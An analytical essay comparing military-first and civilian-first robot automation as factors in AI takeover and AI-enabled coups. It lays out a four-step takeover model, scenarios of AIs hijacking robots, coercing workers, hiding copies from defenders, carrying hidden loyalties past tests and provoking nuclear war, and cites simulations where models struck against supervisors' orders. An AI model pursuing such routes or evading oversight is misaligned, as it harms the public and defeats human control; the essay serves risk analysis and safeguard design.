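Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. If robots doubled every three months, the fleet would quadruple in the six months it took to build a factory. Builders can partly make up for delays by starting many factories at once, but they then have to commit materials long before the factories produce anything. Parts also limit growth, because the world currently makes enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

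Chips may be the most important uncertainty for self-sufficient AI. A reader of Binder's work suspected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be very difficult, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so heavy spending should overcome the delays, but said he hadn't studied this in detail. His figure for the computing power needed to replace a human brain also comes from an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

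Estimates of how fast an industrial explosion could go don't show how likely one is. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of the century. It defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. AI has improved greatly since then, but the review's warning about applying economic models far beyond anything economists have observed still holds.

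Binder also calculates that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people who lose other jobs can move to the remaining tasks, which would be difficult if many of those tasks were at remote mines. But if he is right, AI could run a much larger economy than today's and still not be self-sufficient, because its factories would stop if the people doing the last 5% of the work died.

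## How early military robots would change the risk of AI takeover

An AI that needed people for the last 5% of the work would have to keep them working, even against their will. Armed robots could help it do that long before any AI was self-sufficient, which is the main reason to think that automating the military first would carry a higher risk of takeover. But weapons help with only part of a takeover, and some ways of taking over don't require robots.

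### Four steps to a takeover

A takeover that used machines would probably involve most of these steps:

1. The AI gains access to machines, because people put it in charge of them or because it breaks in.
2. It coerces or disables the people who could stop it.
3. It holds on for years while people try to regain control.
4. It stops needing people at all.

The first three steps are enough for a takeover, since an AI with lasting control over living people has already taken over.

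| Step | Military-first path | Civilian-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Fewer machines, often better guarded | More machines, many on ordinary networks |
| Coercing or disabling opponents | The machines are already armed | The AI must find or make weapons, or threaten to stop supplies |
| Holding on | Force lasts as long as people keep supplying it | The AI can withhold food, power and goods, but people still run the army |
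| No longer needing people | Little help | Most of what the AI would need |

An AI may easily gain access to robots on either path, because their owners may give it control. TechSpot describes a demonstration by Scout AI in which AI agents built on general models ran a whole attack, with nobody intervening in real time. An off-road vehicle drove to its waypoint, launched drones and sent them towards an unarmed truck, where one drone blew itself up. An AI with that job would only have to stop following orders to take over the weapons, without breaking into any system. A robot foundation model that runs a warehouse could take over its robots in the same way.

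The paths differ most at the second step. An armed drone can fly to a parliament, while a driverless mining truck, though heavy enough to kill people, works in a remote pit and can't drive anywhere else without a map.

Civilian robots could still serve as weapons if they were skilled enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoids built for warehouses, factories and homes. The AI makes several biological weapons and uses the robots to spread them. Once people can no longer resist, it gradually rebuilds the infrastructure it needs. Today's humanoids, which struggle to handle cables, are a long way from doing this. But the scenario wouldn't need a large fleet. Coefficient Giving suggests a robotic system able to run a biology laboratory by itself, or to attack world leaders, might be enough for a catastrophe.

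### Force before factories

If armies automate first, people will still run the farms, power stations and chip factories when the first big robot fleets arrive. That gives people a strong bargaining position, because an AI's chips would eventually stop if people refused to work. Armed robots weaken that position, because an AI could use them to guard a power station, threaten the staff and punish anyone who walked out.

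Weapons would also help an AI avoid being switched off. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs attempting a takeover would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Without weapons, they would have to hide it or put it in the name of human allies. If they already operated many military drones, Karnofsky thinks defending some territory could be fairly easy.

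Human soldiers can refuse orders, which is a check on whoever commands them. Coefficient Giving points out that most dangerous physical actions today need several people to agree. An army of robots would remove this check on a hostile AI, as it would on human coup leaders.

An AI could do much less with current military robots than their number suggests, so for now the danger lies mostly in the fleets that armies are planning. A person steers nearly every Ukrainian ground robot, so an AI that took over the control links would have to do the driving itself. General models are still too slow for that, although a smaller specialised model might manage. The robots would also still need soldiers to load ammunition and change batteries, and those soldiers would soon notice that the robots were attacking the wrong side. At sea, the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel out with a carrier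 strike group only in October 2026, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*.

### How rivals press each other to hand over decisions

Suppose an air defence officer has to approve every shot, and each approval takes ten seconds. An enemy sends 100 drones that will all arrive within two minutes. The officer can approve only 12 shots in that time, so the army changes the rules and lets the officer approve all shots in an area in advance. The enemy faces the same problem when the army sends its own drones, and makes the same change. Both sides now let their machines choose targets, although neither wanted to, because either would lose if it alone refused.

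Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to cede authority through many small decisions that each look sensible. No AI has to seize this authority, because armed forces would hand it over to avoid being outmatched. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that a government could look irresponsible if it declined to adopt a better system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that automated forces could escalate a war before anyone could intervene, and compares this to a stock market crash caused by trading software.

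Some of this pressure is already visible in planning software. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a system built for speed. A commander can still reject every option, but checking them becomes the slowest step in the process and therefore an obvious one to cut.

Governments might give AI authority even where speed doesn't matter. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. One possible reason is that a threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no frightened leader can call it off.

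If AI replaced military personnel, people could no longer disobey when following procedure would be dangerous, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. A warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov was supposed to notify the leadership, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow this kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build one that couldn't.

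They also review two studies in which language models played military or political leaders in simulations. All five models in the first study tended to escalate. In the second, which tested 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models have changed a great deal since, and a model may act differently when it treats the exercise as a game, so these results are weak evidence about what a current system would do in a real war. But they are a reason not to assume that a machine in Petrov's position would have been more cautious.

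Armies are handing over authority to AI more slowly than the theory might suggest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow adoption, using autonomous drones as the example. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed adoption, but *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command needs legislation and has a target date of October 2027. In peacetime, a military bureaucracy can resist the pressure from rivalry for years.

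However, people can come to rely on AI before they formally give it authority. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

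Nobody had given that model authority over anything, and no robots were involved. The incident supports the worry about handing judgement to AI, but it weakens the link between that worry and the order of automation, because an army with only human soldiers can still attack the wrong ship if it believes what an AI has written.

### Why an army can't easily switch its robots off

A government that discovers a fault in its army's drones during an invasion has no ready alternative, whereas passengers could still take a taxi or drive when California barred Waymo from its freeways. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would have to keep relying on military AI because removing it would endanger the state. Governments might even keep running a system they suspected of disloyalty.

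Governments have previously accepted large risks because they feared losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Even a 10% chance is more than 30,000 times the risk that the physicist Arthur Compton considered acceptable for the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues are discussing a race to automate AI research, but a government that was losing a war would face much the same choice about military robots.

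Cotra expects this dependence to be total by the time AI production reaches supremacy. By then machines would run civilian industry as well as every army, so her forecast alone doesn't favour either path. On the military-first path, armies would become dependent in this way sooner, while the rest of the economy still ran on human labour.

No army yet depends on robots so heavily that it could not fight without them. One Ukrainian brigade kept fighting when bad weather and a shortage of machines forced it to rely less on robots, and the Russian army kept fighting after its units lost Starlink in February. Both still had people who knew how to do the work without robots. An army that had dismissed most of its infantry ten years earlier might not be able to find enough people with those skills in time.

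### Why weapons may not be enough

The opposite view is that armed robots are a poor basis for a takeover because they can't maintain themselves. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. They compare losing control of a single weapon to an industrial accident.

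Ukraine's experience supports this. Its defence ministry ordered 22,000 ground robots in less than eight months. If each lasts four missions, together they could make 88,000 trips, enough for less than three months at the rate of trips in November. Robots would last longer if Russian drones weren't attacking them, but they would still need batteries, tracks and mechanics.

An accident is a much better comparison for one machine than for a fleet. A boiler explosion at one factory doesn't make other factories' boilers explode, but if one model controlled thousands of weapons, the same flaw or hidden aim could affect all of them at once. Soldiers and factory workers would probably also keep supplying the weapons with ammunition as long as they believed the orders came from their own government.

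Weapons can't mine, build or repair. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone and carry on alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could rule people, because they could do that work for it.

Dubber and Lazar also expect physical controls and human overrides to limit the damage. For example, a weapon might have a mechanical switch that only a person can set, or run on a network not connected to the internet. Armies have used such precautions for nuclear weapons, but their robots are often less isolated. Many Ukrainian ground robots depend on Starlink. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 left the US Navy's drone boats drifting off California and halted operations.

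A military robot that loses contact with its operators can stop, go home or carry on with its mission. Stopping is the safest rule for guarding against a rogue AI, but it lets an enemy disable the whole fleet with a jammer. The same choice arises if the ship that controls a group of drones sinks. In a hard war, commanders may well prefer robots that carry on, and an override sent by radio can't reach those robots while the jamming lasts.

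Requiring soldiers to fit every battery and load every shell by hand may be a more reliable safeguard than a radio override, because the soldiers can refuse. Armies have good reasons to automate these jobs, which are dangerous and need a lot of people, but doing so would remove one of the simplest ways to stop a robot fleet.

### Would early failures be a useful warning?

Fielding military robots early could reduce the risk of takeover if the robots failed while AI was still too weak to take over. Governments would then learn what goes wrong before similar failures could lead to a takeover.

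There is some evidence that warnings get a response. Biddle describes how American politicians proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and even a halt to AI development, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had broken into other companies' networks during tests. But proposals are easy to make, and the US Army has meanwhile been looking for contractors to build hacking agents for it.

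Military failures may also be poor warnings. The public learned about the Chinese ship months after the event, while Waymo's cars made their mistakes in front of other drivers and the highway patrol. A serious military failure could also start a war. Fujimoto and Benz cite the argument that if one country's AI caused an accident that another took for an attack, calming the situation would be extremely hard. The first country might be unable to explain what its system had done or promise that it wouldn't happen again.

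Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough. In a revolution, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. AIs that planned a takeover could likewise behave well until they were strong enough. Early failures would mostly come from clumsy systems, which are useful to learn from but may differ a lot from a capable system hiding its aims. Civilian robots seem a better source of early warnings than military ones, because they fail more publicly and with less at stake.

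### The case that software agents are worse than robots

Dubber and Lazar compare rogue weapons to industrial accidents to draw attention to military AI cyber agents, which they consider more dangerous. These agents plan and carry out hacking operations by themselves. They need no fuel or ammunition, and they can copy themselves. An agent could also spread parts of its model across many computers and store each part more than once, so that the rest would keep working if defenders found a few. Defenders would have to find every copy to be sure the agent was gone.

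Military agents would be especially dangerous because of their targets. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build them to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, since threatening these gives a country leverage over its enemies. Small countries might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership. Fear of falling behind would push governments to use the agents before testing them properly.

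Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- AI agents may be too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that networks are much tidier than the physical world, because each packet of data carries labels that software can read. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were only a few hundred kilobytes each and couldn't adapt, yet they did more than $14 billion of damage.
- Defenders might notice a large model copying itself. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection, and an agent could put full copies only on idle AI chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere.
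- Governments could agree to a ban. They think it would probably fail, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and very hard to inspect.

The second reply is the least convincing. A worm can run on almost any computer, while a capable AI model needs expensive chips whose owners are likely to notice someone else using them. Dubber and Lazar accept that a model split between distant computers would run slowly, but call this an engineering problem that determined governments could solve within a few years.

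In June 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) has since described an early-stage programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, in which US Army Cyber Command is developing agents to move through enemy computer systems and "neutralize" targets without human direction. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed also show that agents can get into systems nobody told them to attack. For a lasting loss of control, the agents would also have to copy themselves and keep running where defenders couldn't find them.

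If Dubber and Lazar are right, whether armies or warehouses get robots first matters less than whether armies release agents like these. But the catastrophe they describe wouldn't necessarily be a takeover. An agent that shut down power grids could kill a great many people without gaining control of anything, and it might cut off its own electricity. Cyber agents would be more useful to an AI trying to take control if there were armed robots to hack, so the two dangers could make each other worse.

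### Slow dependence on civilian machines

The civilian-first path could also end badly without anyone being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't. Business then moves too fast for human managers, so companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually, essential services can't run without AI, people have lost the skills to replace it, and switching it off would do more harm than anyone will accept.

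Cotra's measures help show how this danger would grow. *M* is the output lost without machines, here counting only those that AI controls. *H* is the output lost without people, which indicates their bargaining power. Suppose a government finds that the AI running its farms, lorries and power grid has been deceiving it. A month without the AI would feel like a severe recession if *M* is 20%, but could cause a famine if *M* is 90%. If *H* has fallen to 10% by then, a general strike wouldn't achieve much either.

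On the military-first path, *H* would stay close to 100% in most civilian sectors for longer. Workers would keep more economic power while the AI gained more physical force.

Dependence doesn't have to end in a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if food deliveries came to depend on dozens of AI systems whose interactions nobody understood, and deliveries then failed, people would have lost control of their food supply, but no AI would be in charge of it. Chin and colleagues also stress that control comes in degrees and at different levels, so losing control of one service doesn't mean losing control of a country.

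Civilians still depend little on AI-controlled robots. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in five areas without causing a crisis. The trucks at the Roy Hill mine had drivers before they were automated, so the mine could probably go back to human drivers if it could find enough who still knew the job. This wouldn't be possible with vehicles that have no cab, such as Einride's lorries.

If society came to depend on robots slowly, there would be time for elections, court cases and new laws. But there may be no obvious moment to act, since each step would save money and few would look dangerous. Starting with civilian robots also wouldn't keep robots unarmed forever, because an economy in which robots could build and repair other robots could produce weapons very quickly, and an AI that controlled the factories could decide to make them.

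### Routes that need no robots

In one scenario that people worried about AI takeover have discussed, the AI first takes over a single country. It might become the trusted adviser of a politician who wins an election, run the government's computer systems, or help stage a coup. With the state's protection, it then spends about a year having robots build more robots, including humanoids to operate existing machinery. It attacks the rest of the world only after this build-up, using engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones.

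The middle stage is the least plausible. A year looks very short given how long even a robot factory takes to build, and other countries might notice the construction and attack. But the scenario shows that an AI could gain political control before large robot fleets exist. Which existing sector was automated first would then matter mainly during the takeover of the first country, where an automated army would leave fewer soldiers who could refuse orders.

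A government's power depends largely on people doing as they are told. Police officers already arrest people because a computer lists a warrant, and most officers have no reason to check who entered it. An AI that controlled the warrant list could have people arrested without using robots.

Karnofsky describes how AIs could gain power with only an internet connection. They could earn money by trading, then use money, threats, deception or honest promises to recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. Having many copies would help. On one estimate he uses, the computing power that trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Some people may not need to be paid. Coefficient Giving notes that a few have already come to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

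An AI could also turn human armies against each other. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers an AI that earns enough to pay for its own computing and so has no single owner who can shut it down. It might spend years posing online as a reliable expert on one country's missiles, then, during a crisis, publish false evidence that the country had moved its warheads. It could also pay a militia to start fighting along a disputed border. Its motive could be ordinary, such as distracting two governments about to restrict its access to chips. The false report about the Chinese ship makes this more believable, since a real military began to act on intelligence that a language model had made up.

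A nuclear war wouldn't give the AI control and might destroy the power stations and chip factories the AI needed. So Panda's scenario is better evidence that an AI could cause a disaster without robots than that it could rule without them.

These routes limit how much the order of automation can matter. If a fifth of the total takeover risk depends on robots, and the military-first path doubles that part, the total rises by 20%. If four-fifths depends on robots, the same doubling raises the total by 80%. Nobody has a good estimate of the share that depends on robots, or of how much the military-first path would increase that part of the risk.

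### Which assumptions change the answer

| Question | Military-first is worse if | Civilian-first is worse if |
|---|---|---|
| What would a hostile AI settle for? | Ruling people who still do the work | Nothing less than doing without people |
| When does AI become capable enough to try? | Soon, while people still run the economy | Later, once factories can run without people |
| Can people still disable the weapons? | No, because armies have automated loading and launch as well | Yes, because the robots need soldiers for every mission |
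| How strong is the pressure from rivals? | Armies are at war or expect to be | Armies are at peace, but companies compete hard |

The first question probably matters most. An AI that wanted to do without people would have to wait for self-sufficiency, which the civilian-first path would bring sooner. An AI willing to rule people could act much earlier, and armed robots would be among its most useful tools. Because the fourth step is much harder than the first three, an AI that tried to take over in the next few years would almost certainly have to rely on people. Military robots would then add more to the risk than civilian ones, provided the AI could keep soldiers and workers supplying them.

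The risk of takeover also depends on how long the gap between military and industrial automation lasts. If armies got large AI-controlled fleets only a year before industry did, an AI would have little time to exploit the gap. A ten-year gap would be much more dangerous, particularly if AI became capable of a takeover early in that decade.

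## Military robots and the risk of a coup

Robots that always obeyed people would remove the danger of an AI acting for itself, but they could make a coup much easier. A general or president who wants to seize power today has to persuade many soldiers to help, or at least not to interfere, whereas robots might obey without being persuaded.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers

Rulers need armed forces to stay in power, but those forces can also overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control, takes this point from the political scientist Milan Svolik. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies.

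Some coups have needed very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed because the rest of the army doesn't resist. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain that most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects.

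Soldiers can break that expectation by refusing orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but key commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted within hours to end it. Several commanders had refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part II* points out that soldiers can also resist less openly, by changing a plan to suit what they see on the ground.

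Soldiers are not a dependable safeguard, though. American courts presume that military orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys can't challenge that presumption unless the order was clearly unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026). The blog post *Reforming military obedience* (2026) quotes the essay's conclusion, which cites research that ordinary people tend to obey even when they have no legal duty to.

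### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider future AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They identify three ways such AI could make coups more likely.

AI that is loyal to one leader could make a coup easier. A leader has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but developers could train AI to obey one person whatever happens. A head of state could demand this openly, as commander-in-chief. The same leader could also replace civil servants with loyal AI, leaving fewer people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

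The second risk is hidden loyalties. An AI might appear to serve the army while secretly working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. If AI already did most of the company's research, the head could order it to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on, until it reached the models that design or run military robots. Armies would test what they bought, but the tests might not detect the loyalty. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. A team that could only question the model missed the objective, while teams that could examine the training data found it.

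The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan a coup, hack the army's robots or design new weapons in secret. Access is already unequal in some cases. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, describes a recent executive order that gives parts of the US government access to the newest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The forum post *The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that Glasswing, a small coalition of organisations that controls access to powerful AI, is an example of this risk factor even if its members have good intentions. A coalition still seems safer than a single owner, because its members can watch one another.

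### Robots that obey both the law and the president

In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival country rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and the army wants them quickly. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict.

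This gap might not show up in ordinary use, because nearly all orders are lawful. Robots that guard a bridge on the president's orders satisfy both rules. If the president then orders them to surround parliament, that order may be unlike any they met in training. Their response depends on how they generalise from thousands of earlier orders, nearly all of which they learned to obey. Davidson and colleagues expect that the robots would sometimes comply.

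The president could make the robots more likely to obey by lying, for example by telling them that terrorists had taken over the building. A robot may know much less about recent events than a soldier who follows the news. The president could also use an AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept, even one that human officers wouldn't take seriously. With a private copy of the robots' software, he could try different orders until one worked. This would be safer for him than sounding out a general, who might report him and get him arrested.

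Parts of this scenario are close to current practice. Davidson and colleagues note that today's military AI only follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for obeying the law. In a January strategy quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but that he couldn't be confident it would make a loyal robot army illegal, because it was not written with robots in mind.

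Officials may not leave such an obvious conflict unresolved, since people have been warning about it publicly. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). The Decoder reports that he worries there would be too few "fingers on the button".

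### Twenty commanders or one program

A made-up example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If identical software replaces the commanders and makes a single decision, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance of full compliance rises to 90%.

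Independence means that knowing one commander's decision doesn't help you predict another's. Real commanders hear the same news, attend the same academies and, if Singh is right, watch one another closely. Suppose the order looks legitimate half the time, when each commander has a 1% chance of refusing, and criminal the other half, when each has a 19% chance. The average chance of refusal is still 10%, but the chance that all 20 comply rises to 42%. If the commanders always copied one another, it would be 90%, the same as for the software.

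The example also assumes that a single refusal stops the coup. If the coup could succeed even if up to five of the 20 commanders refused, the plotters would have enough support about 99% of the time, so they would do better with people than with the software. Having many commanders therefore protects a country mainly when a few refusals are enough to stop a coup, perhaps because they encourage others to refuse.

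Developers could also make software safer than people. It would have to refuse unlawful orders 88% of the time to match the 20 independent commanders, and developers could aim much higher. They can test software on thousands of unlawful orders and correct its mistakes before an army uses it, which nobody can do with generals. Plotters also can't pressure software by threatening its career or family, because it has neither.

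But a leader may get more than one try. If software refuses 88% of the time and a leader can try 20 differently worded orders, each with an independent chance of working, at least one will work about 92% of the time. Even if the software refuses 99.9% of the time, 1,000 such tries would give the leader a 63% chance of success. Davidson and colleagues therefore want many independent groups to search for rare failures before armies deploy such systems.

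### Would law-following robots prevent coups?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, to avoid creating "AI henchmen" that serve their owners whether or not an order is legal. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give AI agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. Applying these proposals to the robots in the scenario would add the missing rule that the law comes before orders.

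One technical difficulty, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), is that developers train modern AI rather than writing its behaviour as fixed rules, so they can't make illegal acts impossible just by adding a line of code.

Another is deciding what the law requires when people disagree. Davidson and colleagues consider several answers and find problems with all of them:

- The robots could follow what the authors of their instructions meant, but the authors might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
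- They could defer to a court or committee, but its members could then stage a coup themselves.
- They could judge for themselves, but someone might find a loophole that they would accept.

Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that AI could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That might work well if a president tried to close parliament by force, but it would help less in a crisis where both sides had a reasonable legal case.

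Robots that only refuse to join a coup may not stop it. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the robots if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A contributor to Lawfare argues that human soldiers who disobey should refuse passively and accept punishment, because active interference could itself lead to a coup. If robots followed the same rule, most of them would stand by while the 10% loyal to the plotter took over the capital. But robots that fought other units based on their own legal judgement could be even more dangerous.

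AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried that a country could also be too stable. The United States exists because colonies broke away illegally, and an army of law-following robots might have prevented that. Davidson agreed that a government that automates its army decides in advance, perhaps unintentionally, whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis. In a dictatorship, law-following robots might enforce the dictator's laws.

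The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without presenting a consensus. Forethought lists basic open questions, such as which laws AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them.

### Operators, officials and the public

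Robots can't replace disobedient soldiers if it takes just as many people to run the robots. With one pilot for each FPV drone, as in Ukraine, a president who wanted 10,000 drones over the capital would need 10,000 willing pilots, as well as mechanics. This is a strong objection for today's machines.

*Automating the Kill Chain* predicts that one pilot will manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred. At that point, a president could control 10,000 drones with only 100 pilots, and could choose them for their loyalty. Supervised autonomy might therefore be enough for a coup. Durability also matters less in a coup than in a war. Ukraine's ground robots often survive only a few trips, but a coup may be over in a day, and the robots might face little resistance.

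After taking the capital, a new government still needs people to accept it and keep the country running. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where the public was so unhappy after a military coup that the country returned to more democratic government. He thinks powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refused to cooperate. Replacing them would take far more than military robots, so on the military-first path, civilian workers could still go on strike.

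A sitting president has an easier task than a colonel who must build a government from nothing, since he already has an administration and some legitimacy. Davidson expects such a leader to use as little force as possible. The president might ignore one legal limit after another and send robots to clear protesters when soldiers would have refused. Early military robots would therefore probably help a president more than a colonel.

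Plotters could also use AI to win over human soldiers. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support. This would serve the same purpose as seizing the radio station, and it could happen in an army with no robots.

### Rulers who distrust their own armies

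Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that authoritarian rulers have an extra reason to want autonomous weapons because their own soldiers may turn against them. Machines would make these rulers less dependent on soldiers and give them more central control.

This is plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer no evidence that any ruler has bought robots for this reason. Russia's slow start with ground robots doesn't settle whether rulers would, because a ruler afraid of a coup would want robots as palace guards and riot police more than as supply carriers at the front. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator could build an army and a police force of totally loyal robots and use them to suppress uprisings.

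Even with robots, such a ruler might still depend on other people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI makes a state more capable but leaves its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Even if a dictator no longer feared his generals, the engineers who update the robots' software might be a threat to him.

Davidson thinks China and Russia face a very large risk that their leaders will use AI to entrench themselves, because those leaders already have so much power. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but calls that number "very made up".

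### When companies own the robots

If civilian sectors are automated first, companies would own the largest robot fleets. Unlike soldiers, who swear an oath to a country or its constitution, warehouse robots do what their owner wants. If one person controlled the company, that person could command a workforce of millions without having to persuade any human workers.

Davidson and colleagues describe how a company could use robots to stage a coup. In their scenario, the company automates its own research and then physical work, and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders. They therefore argue that governments should judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its owner says it is for.

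The company would face obstacles that a president would not. Its robots would start out unarmed, and the state would still have an army of human soldiers who could enter the factories. Arms manufacturers have long had plenty of weapons, but Davidson knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He attributes this to the companies needing soldiers to operate the weapons and the army buying from several suppliers. Both protections would disappear if weapons operated themselves and one company's AI designed them all.

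A company could instead try to take over the army's own robots through hidden loyalties in their AI models. A president could demand loyal robots in public, but the company would have to keep its secret for years, and someone might examine a stored copy of a model five years later with a better test. The loyalties would also have to spread to perhaps hundreds of different military systems, past security staff already looking for foreign sabotage.

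Filan suggested that executives might also hold back for fear that, if they could hide a loyalty in an AI, the AI could be hiding aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have better tests than anyone outside, but he agreed that the worry could make some executives pause.

Robot owners could also gain great power without a coup. If one company's robots delivered most of a city's food, its owner could single-handedly stop the deliveries, as a strike would. Private companies already have some power of this kind over armies, as Russian units found when they lost Starlink. Davidson and colleagues also describe a company that grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's wealth, possibly without breaking any law.

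The military-first path therefore seems to make a coup more likely, at least at first. It would give robots to people who already command armed force and remove the soldiers who might stop them. The civilian-first path would leave those soldiers in place for longer, but this advantage would shrink once civilian robots could produce weapons quickly without human help.

### Splitting up command

Most proposed remedies are meant to restore the need for several people to agree. Davidson and colleagues suggest most of the remedies below, and Forethought adds geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside a set area.

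| Proposal | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many officers each command a few robots | One general using the whole fleet | The officers may all obey the general |
| Several people approve large operations | A leader acting alone | Approval takes time in a war |
| Several companies supply the AI | One hidden loyalty reaching every robot | The suppliers may all rely on the same model |
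| People can switch the robots off remotely | Robots continuing a coup | An enemy might use the switch |
| Robots can't fire on citizens at home | Robots attacking protesters | A leader may call the protesters foreign invaders |
| Outside bodies review records of AI use | Secret preparations | The review may come too late |

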